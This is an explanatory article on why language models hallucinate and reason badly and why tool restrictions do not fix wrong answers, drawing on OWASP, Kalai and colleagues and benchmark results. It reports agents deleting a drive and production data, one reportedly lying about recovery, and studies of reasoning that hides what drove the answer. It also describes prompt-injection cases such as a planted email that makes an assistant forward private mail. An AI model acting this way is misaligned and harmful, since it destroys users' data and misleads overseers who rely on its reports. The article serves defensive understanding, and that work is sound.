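# Hallucinations and reasoning errors in language models: why limiting tools does not remove them, and what does reduce them

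## What separates a wrong answer from a misused tool?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft letters and write code. Much of their output is correct, but a model may also cite a court case that does not exist or add up a column of figures wrongly, and these errors read as fluently as the correct text around them.

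Developers increasingly connect models to other software, so that the output can send an email, edit a file or make a payment. A mistake can then do damage before anyone reads it. The standard precaution is to restrict what the model can access, but a customer service chatbot with no access to other software can still give a passenger the wrong refund rule. Wrong answers and misused tools come from the same mechanism but do harm in different ways, so a measure that prevents one kind of harm may not prevent the other.

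### How text becomes action

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, in which each token depends on everything before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

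This formula has no term for truth. Training makes true sentences probable in many cases but, for several reasons, not in all.

A tool is an external function that a model can call, such as web search, code execution, email or payment. The model still only produces text when it calls a tool. The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments in the model's input. To send an email, for example, the model writes the name of the email function, an address and a message in the agreed format. The surrounding program recognises this text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

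An agent is a model that calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, describes agents as systems in which the model's output determines which step the software runs next. The model generates both a paragraph and a bank transfer as a string of probable tokens. The difference is whether a person reads the string or a program executes it.

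### Three ways to go wrong

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that isn't supported by the source it is attributed to. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false. A summary of a contract is unsupported if it reports a thirty-day notice period when the contract has no notice clause. This would be a hallucination even if the law required thirty days' notice, because a reader who trusts the summary would wrongly believe that the contract contains the clause.

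A reasoning error is a faulty step from premises to conclusion, such as a wrong calculation or an invalid inference. It can occur even when every premise is true. For example, if a leaflet gives a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram and a patient weighs 62 kilograms, a model that copies both numbers correctly but concludes that the patient needs 1,030 milligrams instead of 930 has made a reasoning error. The conclusion is also a false statement, so the two categories overlap. The separate name is useful because the fault lies in the step rather than the facts, so supplying better facts will not correct it.

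Tool misuse is a harmful or unauthorised action through a tool, whether the cause is an attacker, excessive permissions or the model's own mistake. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02* (2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which a developer asked Google's AI coding assistant to clear the project cache and the agent deleted the entire D: drive, with no attacker involved. Adversa AI sells security testing for agents and so has an incentive to pick dramatic cases, but OWASP also recognises this type of failure in its separate list of risks for agents. The entry on tool misuse, as summarised in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, names ambiguous prompts, excess privilege and poisoned inputs as causes, and only the last requires an attacker.

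The terminology is not fully settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation", which it defines more broadly than hallucination is defined above, so that a confidently stated wrong sum would qualify. Its July 2024 generative AI profile (AI 600-1) applies the term to false or erroneous content that a system generates and presents with confidence. The term also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system generated earlier in the same context.

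One objection to the term "hallucination" is that it comes from human perception, and a language model perceives nothing. "Confabulation" has a similar problem, since psychiatrists use it for patients who fill gaps in memory without knowing it. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) that the same process produces true and false sentences with no regard for which is which, so a word that suggests an occasional malfunction is misleading. They have a point about the mechanism, but most researchers and benchmarks use "hallucination", and the word does little harm as long as it refers to a property of the output and not to a state of mind.

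### Deception and prompt injection

A false statement is deceptive only if the speaker makes it in order to give somebody a false belief. An invented citation need not involve any such aim, since it typically appears where a real one would have worked just as well.

An error and a lie can look identical in a model's output. Adversa AI also lists a July 2025 incident in which an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted production data and then, in the security firm's words, "lied about recovery". A model asked whether lost data can be recovered will generate a likely-sounding answer, which can be wrong without any intent to deceive. To establish deception, an investigator would need more than a single false sentence, for instance intermediate output in which the model had the correct information, or a pattern of false statements that appears only where they bring some advantage.

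Prompt injection is a way of causing failures rather than a type of failure. An attacker places text where a model will process it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the text changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. A legitimate user's input can also do this by accident. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing software, explains in its guide to the OWASP list that the technique works because the developer's instructions, the user's message, retrieved documents and tool results all reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes injection as a vector, or way in, that leads to a range of bad results.

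Prompt injection is therefore a cause of failures, not a type of failure. The same planted sentence could make an assistant forward private mail, which is tool misuse, or summarise a contract falsely, which is a wrong answer. Attackers can also cause wrong answers without planting an instruction, because false claims on a web page can mislead a model that treats the page as evidence.

### Belief or execution

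A simple test sorts most cases. Did the harm come about because somebody believed the content, or because a program executed an action?

A wrong answer can do harm just because someone believes it, as Air Canada's chatbot clearly shows. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recounts that the chatbot gave travellers wrong information and the airline lost the lawsuit that followed. The chatbot did not have to move money or alter a booking to cause this. The same document describes a hypothetical company that offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure that it is accurate enough. As with Air Canada, there is no attacker, but patients come to harm and the company loses in court.

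OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives a good example of harm through execution. A personal assistant has access to a mailbox to summarise incoming messages, but the extension its developer chose can also send mail. A malicious email arrives with hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. The attack works whether or not the mailbox's owner believes the summary or even opens it. OWASP proposes an extension that can only read mail, a login with read-only scope, or a rule that the user reviews every draft and presses "send". Any one of these would have stopped the theft without affecting the accuracy of the summaries.

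However, an error can involve a tool without being a misuse of it. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by a security vendor, describes a hypothetical developer's assistant that inspects a codebase and files a ticket for anything that looks broken. The model hallucinates a vulnerability and files a ticket marked critical, and an engineer spends three hours hunting for a flaw that does not exist. The developer had authorised exactly this kind of tool call, and the engineer lost the time because they believed the ticket. Without access to the ticket system, the assistant could have printed the same false finding in a chat window, and the engineer could have lost the same three hours.

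Some cases involve both a wrong answer and a misused tool. Coding assistants sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. OWASP describes how attackers can exploit this. They query popular assistants to learn which invented names come up often, then publish malicious packages under those names in widely used repositories. When a developer trusts the suggestion and installs the package, the attacker's code runs. Here a person believes the hallucination before the code is executed, but an agent with permission to install packages could go through the whole sequence without anyone believing it.

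The package case also shows the difficulty of defending against only wrong answers or only misused tools. Checking that the recommended package exists would have caught the original hallucination, but this check fails once an attacker registers the name. Allowing installation only from an approved list would still block the package, but it would not prevent other false statements in the same conversation.

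The test classifies harms, but an error can occur without causing any. An invented citation is still a hallucination even if a reader notices and deletes it. A system may also run for months in a setup where one bad output would cause a disaster, while every output happens to be acceptable. In its advice on overreliance, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists two routes to harm together. Trust in a model becomes a bigger problem when people base business or security decisions on its output, or when the output triggers actions through automated workflows.

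### Where OWASP draws the line

OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications is the best-known attempt to apply this distinction in security practice. It isn't legally binding, but Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. Two entries on the list are relevant.

Excessive Agency is the weakness that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. In its 2025 text, OWASP adds that this holds "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", and it lists hallucination and prompt injection among the triggers. The weakness is a condition of the system, in which a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. Tool misuse is an event that this condition makes possible or worse, but it can also happen without the condition. For example, an agent whose whole job is to send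 invoices can send one to the wrong customer.

The Misinformation entry covers false or misleading output that appears credible. The corresponding entry in the 2023 edition was called Overreliance, and Respan interprets the new name as a shift in focus from the user's behaviour to the output. The 2025 text describes hallucination as a major cause of misinformation, alongside biased training data and incomplete information, and keeps overreliance as a related problem that makes the effects worse. No edition has a separate entry for reasoning errors, which fall under Misinformation when they mislead someone. This grouping is workable for a security list, but it obscures a distinction that matters when choosing a remedy.

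OWASP's August 3 edition (2026) moved Excessive Agency from sixth place to third and Misinformation from ninth to seventh. For Excessive Agency, it recommends minimising the tools an agent can use, the functions within each tool and the permissions behind them. For Misinformation, it recommends grounding answers, which means tying them to supplied or retrieved sources that support them, and verifying claims before anything acts on them. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by Citadelo, another security firm, gives the name of the verification step as "Claim-Check-Act", in which the developer puts a check between the step that generates a claim and the step that executes something.

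That last piece of advice reflects a change in the definition. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 entry covers output credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. Only the first of these involves belief. OWASP has in effect extended Misinformation to cases that the sorting test places under the other entry, because "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", as Invicti quotes the document. The broader definition is reasonable as a warning, but it means that one incident can belong under both entries, and that readers cannot always tell from the label how the harm happened.

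Earlier editions of the ranking relied only on practitioners' votes, but the 2026 edition also uses incident data. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to read the records. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 6,639 of the records, about 86%, had enough detail to sort. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders say they gave the vote more weight because one noisy year of data should not overturn the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

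The practitioner vote and the incident record agreed on Excessive Agency. They diverged most on Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the record. It placed seventh overall because the vote has a weight of 0.75 and the record 0.25. With those weights, a hypothetical entry that came ninth in the vote and second in the record would average 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, compared with 5.5 if the weights were equal.

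The gap is decent evidence that security practitioners underrate wrong answers, but weaker evidence of how common those answers are. The record includes only reported incidents, not the total number of answers or tool calls, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Outsiders can also easily spot an invented court case in a public filing, whereas a company may keep quiet about an agent that damaged its own files. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, but OWASP kept it first, arguing that strong defences keep the public count low. That may be right, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare for some other reason. The high count for Misinformation is harder to explain away, because underreporting could only have lowered it.

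## Why do language models invent facts and reason badly?

Language models almost never misspell "Wednesday" and seldom get the capital of France wrong, yet they readily make up birthdays, dissertations and court cases. They generate all of this text the same way, by calculating probable next tokens, so a good explanation has to show why some errors are common and others rare.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised for *Nature* in 2026) gives the most developed explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, when they wrote it. The paper opens with a small test of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. The researchers asked it three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

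### Writing true statements is harder than recognising them

Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model so that its probabilities match a huge collection of text as closely as possible, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into something useful, such as an assistant that answers questions. The mathematical argument about invented facts concerns pretraining.

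Its central idea is that a program that writes only true statements must, in effect, be able to tell true statements from false ones. If no program can tell them apart on some subject, a model trained on that subject will write false ones.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E. They assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Then they set a sorting test, in which half the examples come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. A model can take this test without any change, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem relates the share of false texts that the model writes to its share of mistakes in the sorting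 test:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error) − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof covers both ways to fail the test. A false text above the threshold adds 1/(2|E|) to the sorting error, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The other failure is a true text below the threshold. Suppose such texts make up 30% of the training distribution. They add 15 percentage points to the sorting error, because training text is half the test. A model that matches its training text must also produce texts from below the threshold about 30% of the time. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V|/|E| of the output. The rest of the 30% must be false statements.

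This also explains the second term, which is small when wrong responses far outnumber valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, in the version of the theorem for questions. For a yes/no question, the term is so large that the bound is useless, and a separate proof covers multiple choice.

The last term, δ, measures calibration by comparing the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the threshold with the share those texts have in the training distribution. This is narrower than the usual meaning of calibration, which is that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Pretraining should make δ small. If the model gave these texts too little total probability, scaling up their probabilities would improve its predictions, so training would already have moved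 in that direction. Kalai and colleagues also cite OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model much less so.

### The singleton rate

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from the name. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper replaces the sorting error with the singleton rate, which one could in principle count. This rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N.

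A corpus might contain 100 million statements of somebody's birthday. Of these, 20 million are the only mention of that person's birthday, perhaps in a local obituary, and the other 80 million repeat the birthdays of 5 million better-known people. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%. (Singletons would be 80% of the people, but the rate is a share of statements.) As a rule of thumb, a base model trained on this corpus will give a false birthday at least 20% of the time, if people come up as often as they do in the training text.

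The full bound is a little weaker. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For the imaginary corpus this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, minus whatever δ is. The third term matters for smaller collections. With a million statements the floor drops to roughly 8%, and with ten thousand it is negative and so rules nothing out. In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, as in the preprint, there is also a result in the other direction. Some calibrated method errs barely more often than the singleton rate, at most about 20.1% in this example, so nobody can raise the floor by much.

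The unavoidable errors concern people who never appear in the corpus. A model may well memorise a birthday from one obituary, so singletons are not necessarily errors, but the singleton rate matters because it estimates how often people missing from the corpus will come up. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. The supplement to the Nature article describes it as using the fraction of samples that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next sample is new. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species, the next butterfly has roughly a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet in the collection.

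The theory fits the observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is near zero. It fits invented references less well. Authors publicise their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so one would expect few singletons, yet false references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the bound is only a minimum, so the error rate can be higher. They suggest that the cause may be a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That may be right, but "poor model" can explain almost any error after the fact, whereas a prediction based on the singleton rate could turn out false. Kalai and colleagues also cite a follow-up study by Miao and Kearns that, in their view, largely confirms the relationship between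 singletons, calibration and hallucination.

### What the bound assumes

The lower bound makes the idealised assumptions that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about things in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. The authors expect real conditions to be worse on each count, so these simplifications weaken the bound little.

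An earlier version of this argument, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), was weaker. It did not include questions or the option of not answering. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their bound becomes vacuous when the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible unseen statements, and that removing this dependence on corpus size requires a further assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

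Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. The inequality holds for any model, but when the miscalibration δ is large, it no longer implies that the model makes errors. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because it produces "I don't know" far more often than ordinary text does. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

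Adding more "I don't know" answers to the training corpus doesn't solve the problem by itself. The theorem holds even though it already counts abstentions as valid texts. A base model will learn to abstain about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, but not necessarily on the questions it can't answer. To avoid errors, post-training has to deliberately make the model's output differ from the training text, so that the model abstains where it would otherwise guess.

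Detecting a gap in a model's knowledge is easier than filling it. No method can recover a birthday that is missing from the training data, but a method might detect that it is missing. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations carried signals about whether its answer was accurate. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. In practice it doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to tests that give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

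However, a company that sells a general assistant can't eliminate errors by having it abstain without making the product less useful. The database program is reliable because it answers so little. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work on a trade-off between validity and breadth. For broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

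### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A separate group of papers claims that no language model can be free of hallucination. The best known, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), defines a "formal world" in which every input has one correct output, given by a function f that a computer could calculate. A model hallucinates if, however much training it receives, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

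The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. One lists all the models and all the questions, then constructs a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
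| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list now has at least one wrong answer. If the correct answer to each question is instead set to differ from the answers of every model listed up to that point, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument holds regardless of a model's size, design or training data.

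The proof is mathematically sound, but it establishes less than the title claims. It shows that no single program is right in every possible world. It does this by defining the correct answers so that every listed model gets some wrong, and nothing suggests that the facts of history, medicine or contract law follow such a pattern. This kind of argument also doesn't establish how often people would ask the questions that models get wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) therefore isn't justified in using it to conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional".

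Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, make this objection precise. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of all queries are question 1, a quarter are question 2, an eighth are question 3, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards fails on infinitely many, but a user would ask one of them only about once in a million queries. They prove that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made as small as one likes, even though the set of failures remains infinite. They conclude that when real systems hallucinate often, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

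Their result shows that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people actually encounter. But the result requires sufficient data, which is missing for a birthday that appears nowhere in the corpus, so it shouldn't reassure anyone about a particular chatbot.

The proofs that hallucination is inevitable also depend on counting abstention as failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates its theorem with a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Any sentence the model produces breaks the condition, and the paper counts silence or refusal as a failure to complete the task. If "I don't know" were always an acceptable answer, a program that printed only those words would never hallucinate, and the theorem would be false. So the proofs establish that no program can answer everything correctly, not that every program must state falsehoods.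 OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain.

Most language models give every string of text some positive probability, so there is always some chance that they produce a false one. Kalai and Vempala noted that this makes the existence of errors almost trivial, and argued that the error rate is what needs explaining. I think that is still true despite later proofs that errors are inevitable.

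### Wrong steps and lost premises

Missing knowledge can't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, and the question contains everything needed to find it. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, and other models gave answers as high as seven. Kalai and colleagues call this an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the prompt. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also uses "hallucination" for both fabricated facts and logical contradictions. But a miscount is a reasoning error, and its cause is different from that of a fabricated fact.

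The likely cause is that the model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which do not directly show the individual letters. In the theorem's terms, the sorting error is high because the model is poorly suited to the task, even if the data are complete.

A starker example is the trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from only the two words before it. It has to treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" identically because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and both openings are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

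A wrong step also affects what follows, since the model computes each new token from all the text so far, including its own mistakes. In the earlier dosage example, the model arrived at 1,030 milligrams instead of 930. If that is a daily amount and the model divides it into three equal doses, each comes to about 343 milligrams instead of 310. The division is correct, so a reader who checks only the last line will miss the error.

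Models can also overlook a premise in their input. A long document may state an exception on page 4 that decides a question on page 90, and the model may draw a conclusion that would be valid if the exception did not exist. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) tested a simple version of this. The experiment gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was at the beginning or end of the set and fell when it was in the middle. In the worst positions, GPT-3.5-Turbo was less accurate than with no documents at all. These models are old and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but the experiment shows that supplying a fact does not guarantee that the model uses it.

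### How errors add up over many steps

A simple model of long reasoning treats it as a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the answer, then

P(correct answer) = pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time (p = 0.99) would reach the correct answer after 100 steps (n = 100) in only about 37% of cases. At 500 steps, the figure falls below 1%. To reach 90% over 100 steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

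This calculation is a useful warning that small error rates per step can add up to frequent failure, but it's a poor forecast because its assumptions are often false. For example, steps are not independent, because errors tend to cluster in the problems a model finds difficult. Suppose that 90% of problems are familiar and every step in them succeeds, while each step in the other 10% succeeds 90% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but over 100 steps the model solves about 90% of the problems instead of 37%, because nearly all the failures occur in the unfamiliar ones.

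The formula also ignores the model's ability to correct its own mistakes. If a model notices and corrects half of its wrong steps, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and the chance of a correct answer over 100 steps rises to about 61%. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance is about 90%. These figures assume that the model never changes a correct step to a wrong one, and how well self-correction works has to be tested for each method. A mistake can also become harder to correct when later text builds on it and makes it look better supported.

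Writing out the steps can make a model much more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to write out its working before it answers. Given the same question about "DEEPSEEK", it spells the word letter by letter, checks each one and counts a single D. Kalai and colleagues report that it counts letters reliably. Writing out the working replaces one hard step with several easy ones. In the simple formula, this changes p as well as n, so the model can be more reliable even though it has more steps to get right.

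### When the written reasoning is not the real reasoning

Readers can't always find a model's reasoning errors by reading its written reasoning, because that reasoning sometimes leaves out what determined the answer. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. Reading the written reasoning may be enough for letter counting, where the model appears to get its answer from the letters it spells out.

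In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong option.

Reasoning models do this too. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

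These percentages show that a sensible-looking argument is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. They don't measure how often the reasoning in ordinary answers is unfaithful, because planted hints are artificial. It is still worth checking whether an argument is valid, but a reviewer who finds it valid can't tell from that whether the model would reason the same way about the next case.

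### Does reasoning training reduce factual errors?

The first prominent evidence suggested that reasoning training, which rewards a model for reasoning that leads to correct answers, might increase invented facts. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) released a system card, a report on testing and safety, for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1.

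OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models hold less knowledge. It said o3 did worse because it makes more claims overall, both correct and false. Accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. The card doesn't state the denominator of the hallucination rate, but if both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no answer to 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. On that assumption, o3 got 12 more answers right and 17 more wrong per 100 questions, and the error rate among answered questions rose from about 25% to 36%. This would be expected if the additional questions were the hard ones, but it could also mean that o3 had become less reliable on questions both models answered. OpenAI said that more research was needed.

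Because o1 was also a reasoning model, the episode can't show that reasoning training makes models hallucinate more, though it is often cited as proof. Testing that would require training the same base model with and without reasoning while keeping everything else the same.

Later results are also mixed. Kalai and colleagues tested four reasoning models from the second half of 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They published each model's accuracy and a score equal to right answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. The table compares these results with OpenAI's earlier figures, again read as shares of all questions.

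| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The two sets of tests may have used different settings, so small differences mean little. The larger differences show that a model can make fewer errors either by getting more questions right, as Gemini 3 Pro did, or by leaving more unanswered. Claude Opus 4.5 got the fewest right of the four newer models, but it gave almost as few wrong answers as Gemini because it left a third of the questions unanswered. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, another small OpenAI model, but made far fewer errors because it abstained more.

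SimpleQA is deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't describe everyday use, but even strong reasoning models answered more than a quarter of the questions wrongly. The evidence so far suggests that the effect of reasoning training on factual error varies, depending largely on what the model knows and how readily it answers when it doesn't know.

### Why the remedies differ

DeepSeek-R1 shows that inventing facts and reasoning badly are separate problems. The model could count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but when asked about Kalai's doctoral dissertation, it answered without searching the web, invented a title and placed the work at Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation has a different title and dates from 2001. Step-by-step reasoning didn't help because the title of a thesis can't be deduced from its author's name, though a library catalogue would have supplied it.

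Kalai and colleagues note that search may not help with miscalculations such as the letter count, since the model already has all the information it needs. Abstaining is also harder, because there is no missing fact to detect. The same is true of the patient's dose. A reference book can supply the milligrams per kilogram, but it will not list the total dose for this patient, so a person or program has to redo the calculation.

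## Why does restricting tools leave wrong answers in place?

Restricting a model's tools limits what other software will execute for it. This can prevent serious damage, but it doesn't supply missing facts or redo calculations, so the model's text is no more accurate, and people or programs may still rely on it. Removing web search can even make answers worse, because the model loses a source of facts.

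### What each restriction guarantees

Most tool restrictions apply after the surrounding program receives a call from the model but before it runs that call. Developers usually combine several restrictions.

An allowlist names the tools that the program will run, and the program refuses everything else. This is useful even against calls to tools that don't exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes agents that execute any call that no safety rule explicitly rejects. If the model invents a tool called "wipe_disk", no rule rejects the call, because nobody wrote a rule for a tool that didn't exist.

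Argument limits restrict what a permitted call can contain. A payment tool might accept only amounts up to $1,000, or only suppliers already on file. Iyer's check combines a basic version of these limits with an allowlist. It looks up the tool's name in a register, then rejects any argument the tool does not declare and any call that lacks a required argument. Finally, it checks that each value has the right type and range, which rules out an amount of "lots".

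Iyer ran ten models on prompts designed to provoke faulty calls and collected 322 such calls. The check rejected them all, but Iyer acknowledges that this was guaranteed, because the same register determines both which calls count as faulty and which the check rejects. A more informative result is that when the models wrote their calls as free text, 13% to 57% of prompts led to a faulty call, depending on the model. Some providers constrain the choice of tokens so that the output has to fit the listed tools and arguments. With that interface, the rate was 0% to 5% for all but the weakest models, although the Claude models' rates were low partly because they sometimes made no call.

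Training can help too. *ToolRLA* (2026) describes a system that lists the valid tools at every step and returns an error if the model names any other tool. About 5% of its initial training examples show a model recovering from such an error. Calls to invented tools fell from about 8% to under 1% on the project's own test set. The developers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which changes caused the drop.

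Least privilege means that each tool, and the login it uses, has only the permissions the job requires. If the assistant's database login can read invoices but can't change bank details, the database will reject any attempt to change them, even when every earlier check has failed.

A sandbox is an isolated environment with its own files and little or no access to the network. Code that deletes everything inside it leaves the rest of the computer untouched, as long as the isolation holds. But a script that adds up the wrong column still runs in a sandbox and returns the wrong total.

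When an action requires approval, the program pauses until a person accepts or rejects the tool call. This guarantees that somebody consented to any call that runs, but not that they had good grounds to.

These restrictions are strong because they don't depend on the model. Whether a bad call comes from an attacker, an ambiguous request or a misread figure, they guarantee that every executed action is a permitted one. But payments of $5,400 and $4,500 to the same known supplier may both be permitted, and only the invoice shows which is right. Iyer makes the same point about calls that carry arguments meant for a different tool. If the arguments happen to fit, checking names and formats can't distinguish the call from a correct one.

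### A lawsuit without a tool call

*Mata v. Avianca* shows that a language model can cause serious harm without taking any action that a tool limit could block. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury he said he suffered on a flight, and the airline asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research the reply. The brief that his firm filed in March 2023 cited court decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines".

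Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed what looked like extracts, but ChatGPT had invented those too. Schwartz had also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case, and it answered yes. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

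The harmful action was the court filing, which a lawyer with full authority to file submitted because he believed ChatGPT's text. The model made no tool calls, so an allowlist would have had nothing to block and an approval screen would never have appeared.

Anyone who searched a legal database for the decisions would have discovered the problem, as Avianca's lawyers did. That search would have worked equally well however many tools ChatGPT had, because it checks the content of the text.

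### A thousand invoices

Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 invoices, writes a memo with the amount due on each, and gets 20 amounts wrong. Its error rate is 2%.

| Set-up | Wrong amounts | Wrong payments by the assistant | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited payment tool | 20 | 20 | Nothing |
| No payment tool | 20 | 0 | Staff who notice errors |
| Payment tool with a $1,000 cap | 20 | Up to 20 | $1,000 per payment |

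Without a payment tool, the assistant can't pay anyone, so it makes no wrong payments. Staff receive 1,000 memos, of which 20 are false, and pay the invoices themselves. If they catch a share c of the false memos before paying, then

wrong payments = 20 × (1 − c)

If they check nothing, c is zero and the company makes the same 20 wrong payments as before. If they catch half, it makes 10. Removing the tool was useful because a person now has to act on the memo before the company pays, and the benefit depends entirely on how many errors that person catches.

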